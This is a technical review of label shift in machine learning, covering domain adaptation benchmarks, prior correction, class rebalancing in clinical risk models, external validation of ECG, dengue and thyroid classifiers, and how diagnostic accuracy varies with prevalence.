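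Success under simulated label shift also doesn't help anyone decide whether to use a correction. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* describes a method for the reverse situation, in which a new scanner changes the images and prevalence stays roughly the same. An outbreak would violate the method's main assumption by changing prevalence. Its developers advise against using it automatically when the cause of a shift is unknown, and the same caution applies to prior correction.

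## Benchmarks of methods that adapt to unlabelled new data

A hospital that replaces its scanner soon has thousands of new images, but labelling enough of them to retrain a model can take months. Researchers have developed many ways to adapt a model using old labelled data and new unlabelled data. These methods allow the new inputs to follow a different distribution from the old ones, but most still depend on the class proportions staying the same, which their developers often don't mention. When the proportions change, adapting a model can be worse than leaving it alone.

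### Why a perfect match puts cases in the wrong class

An image classifier first turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and then uses them to choose a class. A new scanner changes the features, so the classifier may choose the wrong class. A common remedy is to train the first step until old and new images have the same distribution of features.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) traces this approach to a bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2007. Apart from sampling error, a classifier's error rate on the new data is at most the sum of three terms: its error rate on the old data, a measure of the distance between the old and new inputs, and the lowest combined error that a single classifier of the same kind could reach on both. Developers can reduce the first two terms without labels for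 the new data, but they can't measure the third, so they have to assume it is small.

The best-known method of this kind is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN). It adds a small second network, the discriminator, which predicts from a case's features whether the case is old or new. Training adjusts the discriminator to make its predictions more accurate and the features to make them less accurate, while the classifier keeps learning from the old labels. This works well if the old and new images differ only in something irrelevant, such as the colour behind a handwritten digit.

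But the discriminator can also use a difference in class proportions to tell old data from new. Suppose half of the old patients are ill and only 10% of the new ones are, while ill and healthy patients look the same as before. Equally sized samples would then contain five times as many ill patients from the old data as from the new, so if the features separate the two classes, a patient who looks ill is more likely to be an old one. Training can only remove this clue by making some healthy new patients look ill or by blurring the difference between ill and healthy patients.

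Once matching has given the features the same distribution in both groups, the classifier must flag the same share of old and new patients. Half of the old patients are ill, so it has to flag 50% to make no mistakes on them. But only 100 of every 1,000 new patients are ill, so flagging 500 of them gives at least 400 healthy people a false alarm. If it flags 10%, it can be right about every new patient, but the ill patients it misses make up at least 40% of the old group. Flagging 30% gives an error rate of at least 20% in each group. The two error rates always add up to at least 40 percentage points, even if a classifier trained without matching would have made no mistakes.

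Zhao and colleagues prove a more general lower bound using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the distance between the old and new class proportions is larger than the distance between the old and new features, the error rates on old and new data add up to at least half the square of the difference between the two distances. The bound is therefore highest when the features match perfectly. For class proportions of 50/50 and 90/10, it is only about 7 percentage points, far below the 40 from direct counting, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a tighter bound may exist. However, their bound also covers imperfect matches and holds even if the old and new data each have their own feature extractor. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that algorithms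 which match features while minimising error on the old data are "fundamentally flawed" when class proportions differ.

Matching features can fail even when the class proportions are equal. Zhao and colleagues construct two datasets, each half positive, that a single rule classifies perfectly. They then match the features perfectly, but the positives in each dataset end up with the same features as the negatives in the other. For any value of these features, a classifier that uses them is right in one dataset and wrong in the other.

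The researchers also trained DANN on three collections of digit images with different class proportions. Accuracy on the new digits rose rapidly in the first ten or so iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the old digits kept improving. The collections also differ in appearance, so class proportions alone may not explain the fall, though the same pattern appeared when the researchers unbalanced the data artificially. A developer without labels for the new data would not see the peak and would probably train past it. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) also gives examples in which training on the old data alone beats matching, and argues that matching is too strict when the two sets of inputs already overlap. Under pure label shift, they usually overlap completely.

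### When one class dominates a batch

A form of adaptation that needs much less computation has a similar fault. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract a feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation. During training, each layer calculates these statistics from the current batch of cases. Afterwards it normally uses fixed averages from the training data, but it can recalculate the statistics from the new cases instead. If a new scanner makes every image darker, subtracting the new mean removes the difference. This often helps, and *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports better overall results with adjusted statistics than with fixed ones.

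However, a feature's mean also depends on the mix of classes. In the earlier example, the test has a mean of +1 among positives and −1 among negatives. A model trained on equal numbers of both sees an overall mean of 0 and flags everything above it. If only 10% of the new cases are positive, the mean of the new cases is −0.8. Recalculating the statistics therefore lowers the cut-off from 0 to −0.8, whereas prior correction would raise it to 1.10, the best cut-off. The adapted model wrongly flags 42% of the negatives, and its error rate is 38%, compared with 15.9% for the unadapted model and 7.0% for the best cut-off. In a batch with no positives, the adapted model would flag half the cases.

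A camera may film one kind of animal for an hour and then another, even if the overall class proportions stay the same. Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Batch Size Can Be One* that even a large batch from such a run reflects the class instead of the change in the images.

*Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies batch normalisation as a key obstacle to stable adaptation. Networks with group or layer normalisation, which calculate their statistics within a single case, were more stable in their experiments. These networks could still fail when the method updated the network to make its predictions more confident, because a network can become very confident by giving every image the same label. Niu and colleagues reduce this risk by skipping cases that would cause large, noisy updates. Their newer version also stores typical features for each class, so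 that classes missing from the current batch are still taken into account. On one network, with a long stream of unevenly mixed classes, this raised accuracy by 21.9 percentage points over their earlier version.

Hwang and colleagues measured the effect of order by giving a network distorted photographs one at a time, either shuffled or sorted by class. With EATA, a method that learns only from predictions it is fairly sure of, accuracy fell from 38.2% on the shuffled photographs to 30.8% on the sorted ones. With the earlier method of Niu and colleagues, accuracy was 35.9% in both cases. To make adaptation less dependent on the mix of incoming classes, Hwang and colleagues derive a fixed target for each class from the original classifier and keep one example per predicted class in memory.

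### RLSbench

Researchers long overlooked these failures partly because standard adaptation benchmarks have nearly the same class proportions in the old and new data. In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) changed the proportions in 14 existing datasets, including photographs and drawings, tumour images from different hospitals, satellite images from different years, online comments, and records of income and hospital readmission. The datasets provide 56 pairs of old and new data. In some pairs only the class proportions differ, but in most the cases within each class also differ, as they would in practice.

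For every pair, the researchers tried the original proportions and four levels of Dirichlet shift, with two draws at each level, giving 560 pairs in total. They multiplied the Dirichlet parameter by each class's original share, so for ten equally common classes, their second most severe level, α = 1, is as uneven as α = 0.1 in the earlier CIFAR-10 experiments. They compared 13 methods, trained more than 30,000 models, and chose all settings without using labels from the new data.

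When class proportions changed little or not at all, adaptation often improved on the unadapted model. At the most severe level of change, every method except Noisy Student was typically less accurate than the unadapted model. Methods designed for changing proportions were also unreliable. When adapting from product photographs to clip art, the accuracy of one such method, SENTRY, fell from 45.8% with the original proportions to 27.3% at the most severe level. The accuracy of FixMatch, a general method that trains on its own confident predictions, fell from 41.5% to 39.4%.

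Garg and colleagues added two steps that work with almost any method. Before each pass through the data, they resampled both sets to contain equal numbers of each class, using the model's current predictions as labels for the new cases. If the predictions are good enough, this removes most of the difference in proportions that would otherwise interfere with matching. After training, they estimated the new proportions from the confusion matrix and applied prior correction. The estimate isn't strictly valid when the cases within each class have also changed, but the correction often helped.

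Under large shifts, the repairs often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points. When the proportions stayed the same, they changed it by less than half a point. The gains in the table are smaller because it averages over all levels of shift. BN-adapt is the method that recalculates the normalisation statistics.

| Accuracy | Unadapted | DANN | DANN, repaired | BN-adapt | BN-adapt, repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
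| Tumour images | 77.0% | 86.7% | 88.8% | 85.7% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 92.6% | 89.2% | 92.9% |
| Satellite images | 69.0% | 60.1% | 54.5% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| Average of 11 image datasets | 68.9% | 70.9% | 71.8% | 69.7% | 70.9% |

On the satellite images, models with adaptation were less accurate than those without it, and adding both resampling and prior correction to DANN lowered its accuracy further. Resampling caused this drop, since prior correction alone raised DANN's accuracy to 61.6%. Resampling probably did harm because it relies on the model's own labels for the new images, about 40% of which were wrong.

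Prior correction also helped some models that had not adapted. It raised accuracy from 86.8% to 89.1% on online comments, where it gave the best overall result, and from 77.4% to 80.0% on income records. On images it made almost no difference on average. For a model trained on photographs and used on paintings, sketches and clip art, it lowered accuracy from 50.5% to 48.2%. The images within each class had changed a great deal, so the old confusion matrix probably gave poor estimates of the new proportions.

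No method was best everywhere. When training stopped mattered as much as many of the repairs. Using labels from the new data to choose the stopping point would have added about 2 points on images and 8 on tabular data. Someone adapting a model to unlabelled data doesn't have those labels, so studies that use them this way report results that are too optimistic.

### When only the energy spectrum changes

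RLSbench mostly combines changes in proportions with changes in the images. *Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics* (Kharuk, 2026) separates the two in a simplified simulation of a cosmic-ray observatory. When a cosmic ray hits the atmosphere, it sets off a shower of particles. Nine detectors on the ground record the shower, and a neural network estimates the energy of the original ray. The distribution of these energies, called the energy spectrum, corresponds to the class proportions and is also what the physicists want to measure.

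The network learned from simulated showers spread evenly over all energies. To adapt it, DANN matched the features of the "real" showers, which were also simulated, to those of showers drawn from an assumed spectrum. One experiment differed only in that the assumed spectrum was wrong. The table gives the error in the estimated spectrum, measured as the average distance that energies, on a scale from 0 to 1, would have to move to turn it into the true spectrum. The last column is from a separate test.

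| What differs | Unadapted | Adapted with DANN | Reconstruction error, new relative to old |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy spectrum only | 0.003 | 0.009 | 1.0 |
| Shape of the detector pulses | 0.055 | 0.005 | about 20 |
| How the signal weakens with distance | 0.143 | 0.014 | about 20 |

The network's lowest error, reached when the training data and new data do not differ, is 0.003. When only the spectrum changed, the unadapted model still had this error, and adaptation tripled it by pulling the estimates toward the wrong assumed spectrum. Stronger adaptation made training collapse. Kharuk concludes that it is best not to adapt under pure label shift. The unadapted network did well partly because the detectors reveal the energy almost exactly. The network's typical error for a single shower was about 0.005. The prior has little influence in this situation, as with classes that barely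 overlap. In a task with more ambiguous cases, the unadapted model could have needed prior correction.

For the other two changes, adaptation reduced the error about tenfold, so physicists need to know which kind of change they face. Kharuk's test trains an autoencoder on the old simulation only. This network compresses each event into a few numbers and then reconstructs the event from them. If it reconstructs new events as accurately as old events it wasn't trained on, the new events are probably of familiar kinds in different proportions. If its reconstruction error is much larger for the new events, the events themselves have changed.

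A ratio of 1 against 20 leaves little doubt, but hospital data may be harder to interpret. Suppose images of ill patients have twice the reconstruction error of images of healthy ones. If the prevalence then rises from 10% to 50%, the average error increases by 36% with the same scanner, which could be mistaken for a small change in the equipment. The test also can't detect a change in what the labels mean, because it doesn't use labels.

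When the spectrum and the weakening of the signal changed together, DANN's lowest error was 0.14, about the same as without adaptation. Kharuk therefore reweights the simulated showers after each pass until their predicted spectrum matches that of the real ones, so that only the physical difference is left to remove. When the assumed spectrum was far off, this reduced the error from 0.09–0.29 to 0.03–0.09, depending on the physical change. When the assumed spectrum was right, ordinary DANN did better, with errors of 0.008–0.030 compared with about 0.05 with reweighting. The weights come from the network's own predictions, so if it overestimates energies, reweighting can reinforce the mistake.

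### Correcting CLIP without knowing its prior

All these methods start from known class proportions in the training set. CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions, has no such proportions to use, because it learned from a huge collection of images and text instead of a fixed list of categories. *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning* therefore assumes that all the categories were equally common in training. It uses EM to keep a running estimate of the new proportions. Early estimates rest on few images, so the method keeps them close to a preset guess and gives the data more weight as more images arrive.

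On ImageNet, the correction raised accuracy by 2.1 to 2.6 points for five versions of CLIP, for example from 68.8% to 71.3%. On 13 other datasets, average accuracy rose from 55.6% to 58.2% for one version and from 66.0% to 67.3% for another. The largest gain was on satellite images, from 31.6% to 40.3%.

It is less clear that these gains come from correcting label shift. Because the old class shares are assumed to be equal, prior correction would multiply CLIP's score for each class by that class's estimated new share, but the published formula divides by it. Suppose CLIP gives an image a 60% chance of being a cat and a 40% chance of being a dog, and an estimated 75% of the stream are cats. Prior correction raises the chance of a cat to 82%, while the published formula lowers it to 33%.

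Dividing by the estimated shares can still help if the stream is balanced and CLIP predicts some categories too often. The shares then mostly reflect CLIP's bias, and dividing by them reduces it. This would fit the results on ImageNet and CIFAR, whose standard test sets contain equal numbers of each category. The images also arrived in random order, so the proportions did not drift during the stream. If most of the images were cats, dividing would push the predictions away from the right answer.

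## Tests of trained models in new hospitals

In external validation, researchers test a model on records from an institution whose data was not used to train it. They leave the model's learned parameters unchanged and compare its output with the institution's existing diagnoses. A new hospital can differ in much more than its class proportions, so when a model does badly there, researchers need a way to tell whether the proportions are the cause.

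### An electrocardiogram model in New York and Boston

*Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, published in September 2026, reports a test of EchoNext-Mini, a neural network for detecting faults in the heart's valves, muscle and pumping, known together as structural heart disease. Doctors normally diagnose these faults with an echocardiogram, which is an ultrasound scan. The model instead uses an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity that is easier to get, along with the patient's age, sex and a few measurements. It gives twelve probabilities, one for each of eleven conditions and one for having any of them.

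The developers trained the model on patients at Columbia University Irving Medical Center in New York. The dataset in *EchoNext* (Elias and Finer, 2026) contains 100,000 ECGs from adults who also had an echocardiogram within a year. Researchers externally validated the model on one ECG from each of 45,878 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The median age was 68 in Boston and 64 in New York, and 69% of the Boston patients were White, compared with 29% in New York.

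The share of patients with any structural heart disease was similar in Boston (47.2%) and New York (43.3%), but the rates of some individual conditions differed much more. Pulmonic regurgitation, a leak in one of the heart valves, was four times as common in Boston (1.6% vs. 0.4%), while pericardial effusion, fluid around the heart, was less than half as common there (0.6% vs. 1.3%).

The model still ranked patients fairly well. Its AUC for the combined label was 0.820 on the New York test set and 0.790 in Boston. For five of the eleven conditions, the two AUCs differed by no more than about 0.01. However, the AUC for aortic stenosis, a narrowed valve, fell from 0.859 to 0.783. Label shift can't explain this fall, because it leaves AUC unchanged, and aortic stenosis was about equally common in both test sets. The patients, the recordings or the labels must have differed in some other way.

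The model's probabilities for individual conditions were far too high. On average, it gave Boston patients a probability between 28% and 42% for each of the eleven conditions, whose true prevalences ranged from 0.6% to 22.4%. For all eleven, its predictions had a worse Brier score than predicting the condition's prevalence for every patient.

### The same error in New York

The model made nearly the same errors on 5,442 ECGs from its own New York test set as it did in Boston, so the Boston errors don't by themselves show that it had failed to adapt there.

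| Condition | True prevalence, New York | Mean prediction, New York | True prevalence, Boston | Mean prediction, Boston |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pericardial effusion | 1.3% | 40.0% | 0.6% | 38.8% |
| Aortic stenosis | 5.3% | 34.3% | 5.1% | 40.4% |
| Right ventricular dysfunction | 7.7% | 32.9% | 5.8% | 35.6% |
| Thickened left ventricle | 19.5% | 40.1% | 22.4% | 41.9% |
| Any structural heart disease | 42.6% | 41.2% | 47.2% | 44.4% |

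Most of the error came from how the developers built the model and was already present in New York. For aortic stenosis, the average prediction was 29 percentage points too high in New York and 35 points too high in Boston, so moving the model accounts for at most about a sixth of the Boston error.

The model's last layer points to the same cause. It adds a constant, called a bias term, to the log-odds of each condition. In a model whose outputs reflect prevalence, this constant is normally close to the log-odds of the condition's share of the training data, which is about −2.9 for a condition that 5% of patients have. In EchoNext-Mini, all twelve constants lie between −0.05 and 0.05, although the most common label is more than sixty times as frequent as the rarest. The model therefore treats every condition roughly as if half of patients had it. This does little harm to predictions of the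 combined label, because nearly half of the patients have some structural heart disease.

The individual outputs matter because doctors treat particular diseases. *FDA-cleared AI tool flags hidden heart disease from a standard ECG* (Shryock, 2026) reports that the full EchoNext, a separate model trained on far more data, has US regulatory clearance for six specific indications. The results for EchoNext-Mini don't show whether the full model has the same fault.

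### Correcting the model without local diagnoses

If a model behaves as if its old class prior were 50%, prior correction only adds the log-odds of the right prevalence to the log-odds of the model's score, because the log-odds of 50% are zero. The researchers used each condition's prevalence in the New York training data. These prevalences come with the published dataset, so a hospital can make the correction before it has diagnosed any of its own patients. With a training prevalence of 5%, for example, a score of 0.40 becomes 3.4% and a score of 0.80 becomes 17%.

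For aortic stenosis in Boston, the true prevalence minus the average prediction went from −0.354 to +0.005. The next table compares this correction with Platt scaling, which uses local diagnoses to fit a constant and a multiplier for each condition's log-odds. The skill columns show how much the predictions improve on the Brier score from predicting the prevalence for every patient. A perfect model has a skill of 1, and a negative skill means the predictions are worse than predicting the prevalence.

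| Condition, in Boston | True prevalence | Mean corrected prediction | Skill, as released | Skill, corrected | Skill, Platt scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aortic stenosis | 5.1% | 4.6% | −3.46 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Thickened left ventricle | 22.4% | 21.1% | −0.19 | 0.063 | 0.066 |
| Right ventricular dysfunction | 5.8% | 11.3% | −2.08 | 0.038 | 0.135 |
| Pericardial effusion | 0.6% | 2.2% | −28.96 | −0.059 | 0.006 |

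For aortic stenosis, the correction, which needs no local diagnoses, did as well as recalibration on tens of thousands of them. For pericardial effusion, it removed nearly all of the error but still left the average prediction almost four times too high, because it restores the prevalence in the training data, which differs from Boston's. A hospital that knows its own prevalence could add the log-odds of that prevalence instead, which also requires no new diagnoses.

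The result for right ventricular dysfunction is harder to explain, because the average corrected prediction, 11.3%, is higher than the prevalence in either test set. One possible reason is that the training data can include several ECGs per patient, as Elias and Finer explain, whereas the test sets have only one. If sicker patients have more ECGs, the condition would be more common in the training data than among patients.

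Adding a constant to the model's log-odds also can't change the gap between high-risk and low-risk patients. For pulmonic regurgitation, the log-odds were spread almost twice as widely as they should have been, and only Platt scaling fixed this. But Platt scaling needs enough positive cases. About 275 patients in Boston had a pericardial effusion, while a hospital with 1,000 diagnosed patients would have around six such cases.

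### Rebalancing as a label shift that developers create

Developers can cause this kind of error by rebalancing the classes, either by resampling the training data or by giving rare cases more weight in the loss function. If both classes end up counting equally, the model learns a prior of 50%. The actual class proportions will be different in the first hospital that uses the model, even if that hospital supplied the data.

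The researchers trace EchoNext-Mini's error to the released model but don't name the training step that caused it. A weighted loss could produce the same pattern, and other developers of heart models use one. For example, *Tracking the Preclinical Progression of Transthyretin Amyloid Cardiomyopathy* describes a model trained with a class-balancing loss to look for a rare heart disease in ultrasound videos.

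In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues studied how rebalancing affects risk models. They used records of 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour in or near an ovary, of whom 20% had cancer. They fitted logistic regressions that predicted cancer from age, tumour size and the number of small growths on the tumour, then tested them on 674 women they had set aside. They trained some models on the original data and others on data balanced by deleting cases without cancer, duplicating cancer cases or creating artificial cancer cases with SMOTE.

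Every model had an AUC of 0.79 or 0.80, so rebalancing did not help the models tell cancers from benign tumours, but it did inflate their predicted probabilities of cancer. This inflation is usually measured by the calibration intercept, the constant added to a model's log-odds to make its average prediction right. The intercept was about 0.06 without rebalancing and between −1.32 and −1.50 with it. A value of −1.44 would be expected from prior correction, because 19.2% of the tumours in the training data were cancers and −1.44 is the log-odds of that proportion.

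Rebalancing raised sensitivity at a threshold of 50% from about 30% to about 70%. The ordinary model achieved similar sensitivity when van den Goorbergh and colleagues lowered its threshold to 19.2%, and its probabilities stayed usable. Using the inflated probabilities from rebalancing, a doctor who referred every woman with a predicted risk of at least 30% would have done more harm than good. This judgement is based on net benefit, the number of cancers found minus a penalty for each false alarm. At a threshold of 30%, seven false alarms cancel out three cancers found.

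### Why developers should measure the error

The size of the error is harder to predict for other kinds of model. Andersen and colleagues measured calibration intercepts for several such models on their clinical datasets. The predicted column in the table below gives the log-odds of the share of positives, which is the intercept to expect if the model has fully learned a prior of 50%.

| Task and model | Positives | Predicted | Data unchanged | Positives duplicated | Negatives deleted | SMOTE |
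| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.05 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, boosted trees | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.27 | −3.42 | −1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours in intensive care, boosted trees | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −0.91 | −3.16 | −0.36 |

Logistic regression behaved almost exactly as predicted, and so did the boosted trees when negatives were deleted. But duplicating positives had much less effect on the intensive-care model. A flexible model can probably learn to recognise the duplicated patients individually, without raising its estimates for everyone else. Subtracting the full 3.03 from this model's log-odds would make its predictions far too low.

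SMOTE causes a further problem because it changes the distribution of features within the rare class. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026), prior correction did not improve the calibration of boosted trees trained on SMOTE data. Average calibration error went from 0.090 to 0.096, whereas flexible recalibration on held-out cases lowered it to 0.026.

Liu also tested class weighting on forests and boosted trees, where it raised the average calibration error only slightly, from 0.052 to 0.058. Weighting therefore seems safer than resampling, but the study included no neural networks. Liu's worst result came from deleting negatives in a dataset with 70 negatives for every positive, which raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the tiny training sets of about 50 cases. However, the comparison behind that conclusion used equally small sets that were also balanced,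 so it can't separate the effect of size from that of the changed proportions.

Tests in other databases have also found no general benefit. According to the review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), Piccininni and colleagues developed and externally validated 1,566 models on four health databases in 2024. Duplicating positives or deleting negatives generally did not raise AUC, and it made the predicted risks too high. The review also found that none of the 71 empirical studies of SMOTE it checked had reported a calibration measure. A developer who checks only AUC and F1 could easily miss the inflated risks, but comparing the average prediction with the prevalence in the model's own test set would usually reveal them.

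### Deciding whom to scan first

A hospital that uses EchoNext-Mini only to rank patients doesn't need to correct it. The test on the Boston records included a hypothetical hospital that could scan only some of its patients. Of every 1,000 patients, about 472 have structural heart disease. If the hospital scans the 100 with the highest combined scores, it finds 90 cases, or 19.1% of the total, compared with 47 if it scans 100 at random. To find half of all cases, it would need to scan 300 patients in order of score, or 500 at random.

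A perfect ranking would find 100 cases with 100 scans, or 21.2% of the total, so the model comes close to the limit. Getting this close is easier when almost half of the patients are ill. The comparison with a random order also overstates the model's benefit, since doctors already try to scan the most urgent patients first.

The uncorrected scores are comparable only within one condition. If a score of 0.40 assumes a prior of 50%, then at Boston's prevalences it corresponds to a risk of about 0.4% for pericardial effusion and about 11% for poor pumping by the left ventricle. A list that ranked patients by their highest score for any condition would treat these two risks as equal.

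### A dengue model in five countries

Prevalence differs much more between places in a test on dengue, a viral infection spread by mosquitoes. Lu, Li and Evans (2025), in *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets*, used five public datasets of patients with possible dengue or other fevers. They fitted a logistic regression on age, white blood cell count and platelet count to each dataset, then tested each model on the other datasets.

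| Dataset | Patients | With dengue | AUC at home | Threshold at home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Philippines, children and adults | 1,573 | 16.3% | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Vietnam, children | 5,726 | 29.7% | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Indonesia, children and adults | 1,486 | 31.4% | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Malaysia, adults | 368 | 45.4% | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Thailand, children | 257 | 60.7% | 0.82 or 0.86 | 0.59 or 0.64 |

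Thailand has two values because its researchers recorded blood counts on two different days. The thresholds roughly follow the prevalence, so a threshold from one country tended to produce high sensitivity and low specificity in another, or the reverse.

At new hospitals, the models' AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.89. The lowest came from a model trained on Thai children and tested on Indonesians of all ages. When Lu and colleagues kept only test patients in the age range of the training data, every AUC was above 0.75. Most of the drop in AUC therefore came from using the models on patients outside that age range, and prior correction could not have prevented it.

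Lu and colleagues then applied prior correction using each test set's true prevalence. By a likelihood-based measure, this improved the probabilities in 20 of 28 pairs of training and test data. It did not improve them in the other eight, even though it used the right prevalence. The pairs reuse the same five groups of patients, so they are far from 28 independent tests.

None of the three methods tested for estimating prevalence from the blood counts was reliable across the datasets. The confusion-matrix method produced some estimates below 0% or above 100%, and its median estimate was 28% too high relative to the true prevalence. The median estimate from the method of Saerens and colleagues was 20% too high. Averaging the uncorrected probabilities had a median error of only 2%, but errors in opposite directions can cancel in a median.

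One likely reason is that "no dengue" means something different in each dataset. The Vietnamese study enrolled children with possible dengue who had been ill for less than 72 hours. The Philippine study enrolled patients with a suspected bloodstream infection and up to 21 days of fever. Patients without dengue probably have different diseases in the two studies, and so different blood counts. If so, the change between datasets is not pure label shift, and both estimation methods treat the difference in other diseases as a difference in how common dengue is.

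### A thyroid model with changed proportions in its test set

*RCAF for patient-level thyroid ultrasound malignancy prediction under leakage-free evaluation and calibration* (Sherif, Elsayed and Deif, 2026) tested a neural network that predicts whether a thyroid lump is cancerous. The lumps were benign in 73.9% of the 3,354 patients used for development and in 52.2% of the 739 test patients. Both groups come from the official split of one public dataset, so the evaluation is closer to the resampling experiments than to a test in a new hospital.

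After recalibration on the development data, the calibration error was 0.006 on that data and 0.039 on the test set. Prior correction lowered the calibration error on the test set to 0.024. It added 0.95 to the log-odds of cancer, which raises a score of 0.50 to 0.72. The network separated the classes almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.993, so few patients had scores near the middle, where the correction would make much difference. The correction relied on the exact prevalence of cancer in the test set, which a hospital would have to estimate.

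Sherif and colleagues used class weights in training, yet the network's probabilities were accurate on the development data. If the network had learned a prior of 50%, as EchoNext-Mini seems to have done, it would have needed almost no correction for a test set in which 47.8% of lumps were cancerous. Choosing a correction therefore requires checking which prevalence a model's probabilities fit, because knowing that its developers used class weights is not enough to tell.

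Sherif and colleagues also tested the network on images from China, where the AUC was 0.914. They first trained it further on Chinese images, and they chose equal numbers of benign and malignant cases for the test. The result shows that the network can be trained to classify the new images, but not how well it would have performed without that training in a Chinese hospital with its natural mix of patients.

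### Changes that happen together

External validation measures the combined effect of everything that differs between two hospitals. The EchoNext-Mini study could separate out the error built into the model because it had data from both hospitals, but it couldn't determine how much of the remaining error came from differences in patients, equipment or labels.

Prevalence and the kind of patient often change together, even within one hospital. In Boston, 31.7% of patients under 65 had structural heart disease, compared with 69.5% of those aged 80 or over. The AUC was 0.773 in the younger group and 0.732 in the older one. A clinic for the elderly would therefore have a higher prevalence and a lower AUC. Higher prevalence alone can't lower the AUC, so the older group's ECGs must be harder to classify, perhaps because even older patients without structural disease have less healthy hearts.

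Differences in record-keeping can also look like differences in prevalence. When a Boston scan report left the field for a condition empty, the researchers counted the patient as not having it, as the New York developers had done. Doctors in New York almost always filled in these fields, but doctors in Boston left the pericardial effusion field empty for most patients. Some of the apparent difference in prevalence may therefore come from missing data. When only reports with the field filled in were counted, the AUC for pericardial effusion fell from 0.765 to 0.680. Neither figure is quite right, since doctors are more likely to fill in the field when they suspect a problem.

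All of these patients had an echocardiogram because a doctor asked for one. In a screening programme for the general public, structural heart disease would be much rarer. If the prevalence were 10% and nothing else changed, a combined score of 0.50 would mean a risk of about 13%. But screening would probably also find milder cases, and EchoNext-Mini was better at detecting severe thickening of the heart muscle than mild thickening. Its sensitivity could therefore fall along with the prevalence, and correcting the class prior would not fix the drop in sensitivity.

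## Reviews of diagnostic accuracy across levels of prevalence

If the label shift assumption holds, a test's sensitivity and specificity should not vary with prevalence. Medical researchers have tried many tests both where a disease is rare and where it is common, so their published results can be used to check it.

### How accuracy varies with prevalence

*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, each of which pooled studies of one medical test. In about one in three, sensitivity or specificity had a statistically significant association with prevalence. Across all 23, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point rise in prevalence. The fall was smallest for tests with a specificity near 95% and largest for those near 50%. Sensitivity showed no consistent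 pattern. The other two thirds are weak evidence that accuracy stays constant, because each meta-analysis contained only 10 to 39 studies and could easily have missed a moderate association.

Even the smallest of these changes can make an estimate of a low prevalence badly wrong. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 90% everywhere, but its specificity is 95% in a clinic where 5% of patients are ill and 92.7% in a hospital where 25% are. That drop in specificity is about the average trend in the review. If the clinic uses the hospital's error rates to correct its count of positive tests, it gets a prevalence of 2.4%, less than half the true figure.

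Accuracy varied far more for some tests. In studies of CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, estimated sensitivity rose from 69% to 98% and specificity fell from 97% to 58% as prevalence increased from 25% to 82%. For a patient with a 30% chance of a clot before the scan, a positive result raises that chance to 89% if the accuracy figures are those for a prevalence of about 30%, but only to 73% if they are those for a prevalence of 57%.

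A much larger analysis in 2023 covered 6,909 accuracy studies from 552 meta-analyses and divided the studies in each meta-analysis into four groups by prevalence. From the lowest group to the highest, the odds of a positive result in an ill patient rose by 47%, and the odds of a negative result in a healthy one fell by 53%. A test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in the lowest group would have a sensitivity of about 85% and a specificity of about 81% in the highest, so its false-positive rate would nearly double.

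### Other reasons for the pattern

*Why sensitivity and specificity were ‘associated with’ prevalence*, a letter replying to the larger analysis, argues that readers should have expected this result because the 6,909 studies cover different tests for different conditions. A study of pulmonary embolism has no logical link with one of a stomach infection. The letter adds that tests need very high specificity where prevalence is low. At a prevalence of 1%, a test with a specificity of 90% would give about ten false alarms for every ill patient, so few doctors would use it for screening.

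The choice of tests could therefore produce a pattern across conditions. It less convincingly explains a pattern within a meta-analysis, because the studies usually concern similar tests for one condition. The 2023 analysis set its prevalence groups separately for each meta-analysis, and it found the same directions when it fitted a model to each meta-analysis and pooled the results.

Mistakes in the diagnoses are a more serious problem. Researchers judge a test by comparing it with a better one, called the reference test, which also makes some errors. Suppose the new test has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, the reference test has 95% for both, and their errors are independent. Where half of the patients are ill, the new test will appear to have a sensitivity and specificity of 86%. Where 5% are ill, half of the patients who test positive on the reference test are healthy, so the new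 test's apparent sensitivity is only 50%. Its apparent specificity is 90%. Apparent sensitivity therefore rises with prevalence and apparent specificity falls, even though label shift holds exactly.

Human readers can produce the same pattern by changing their threshold. A radiologist who expects many clots may reasonably call more doubtful scans positive. In the earlier example with two normal distributions, moving the cut-off from its best value at 10% prevalence to its best value at 50% raises sensitivity from 46% to 84% and lowers specificity from 98% to 84%, even though the patients within each class haven't changed. Software with a fixed threshold would not behave like this, so studies of human readers may overstate the problem for classifiers.

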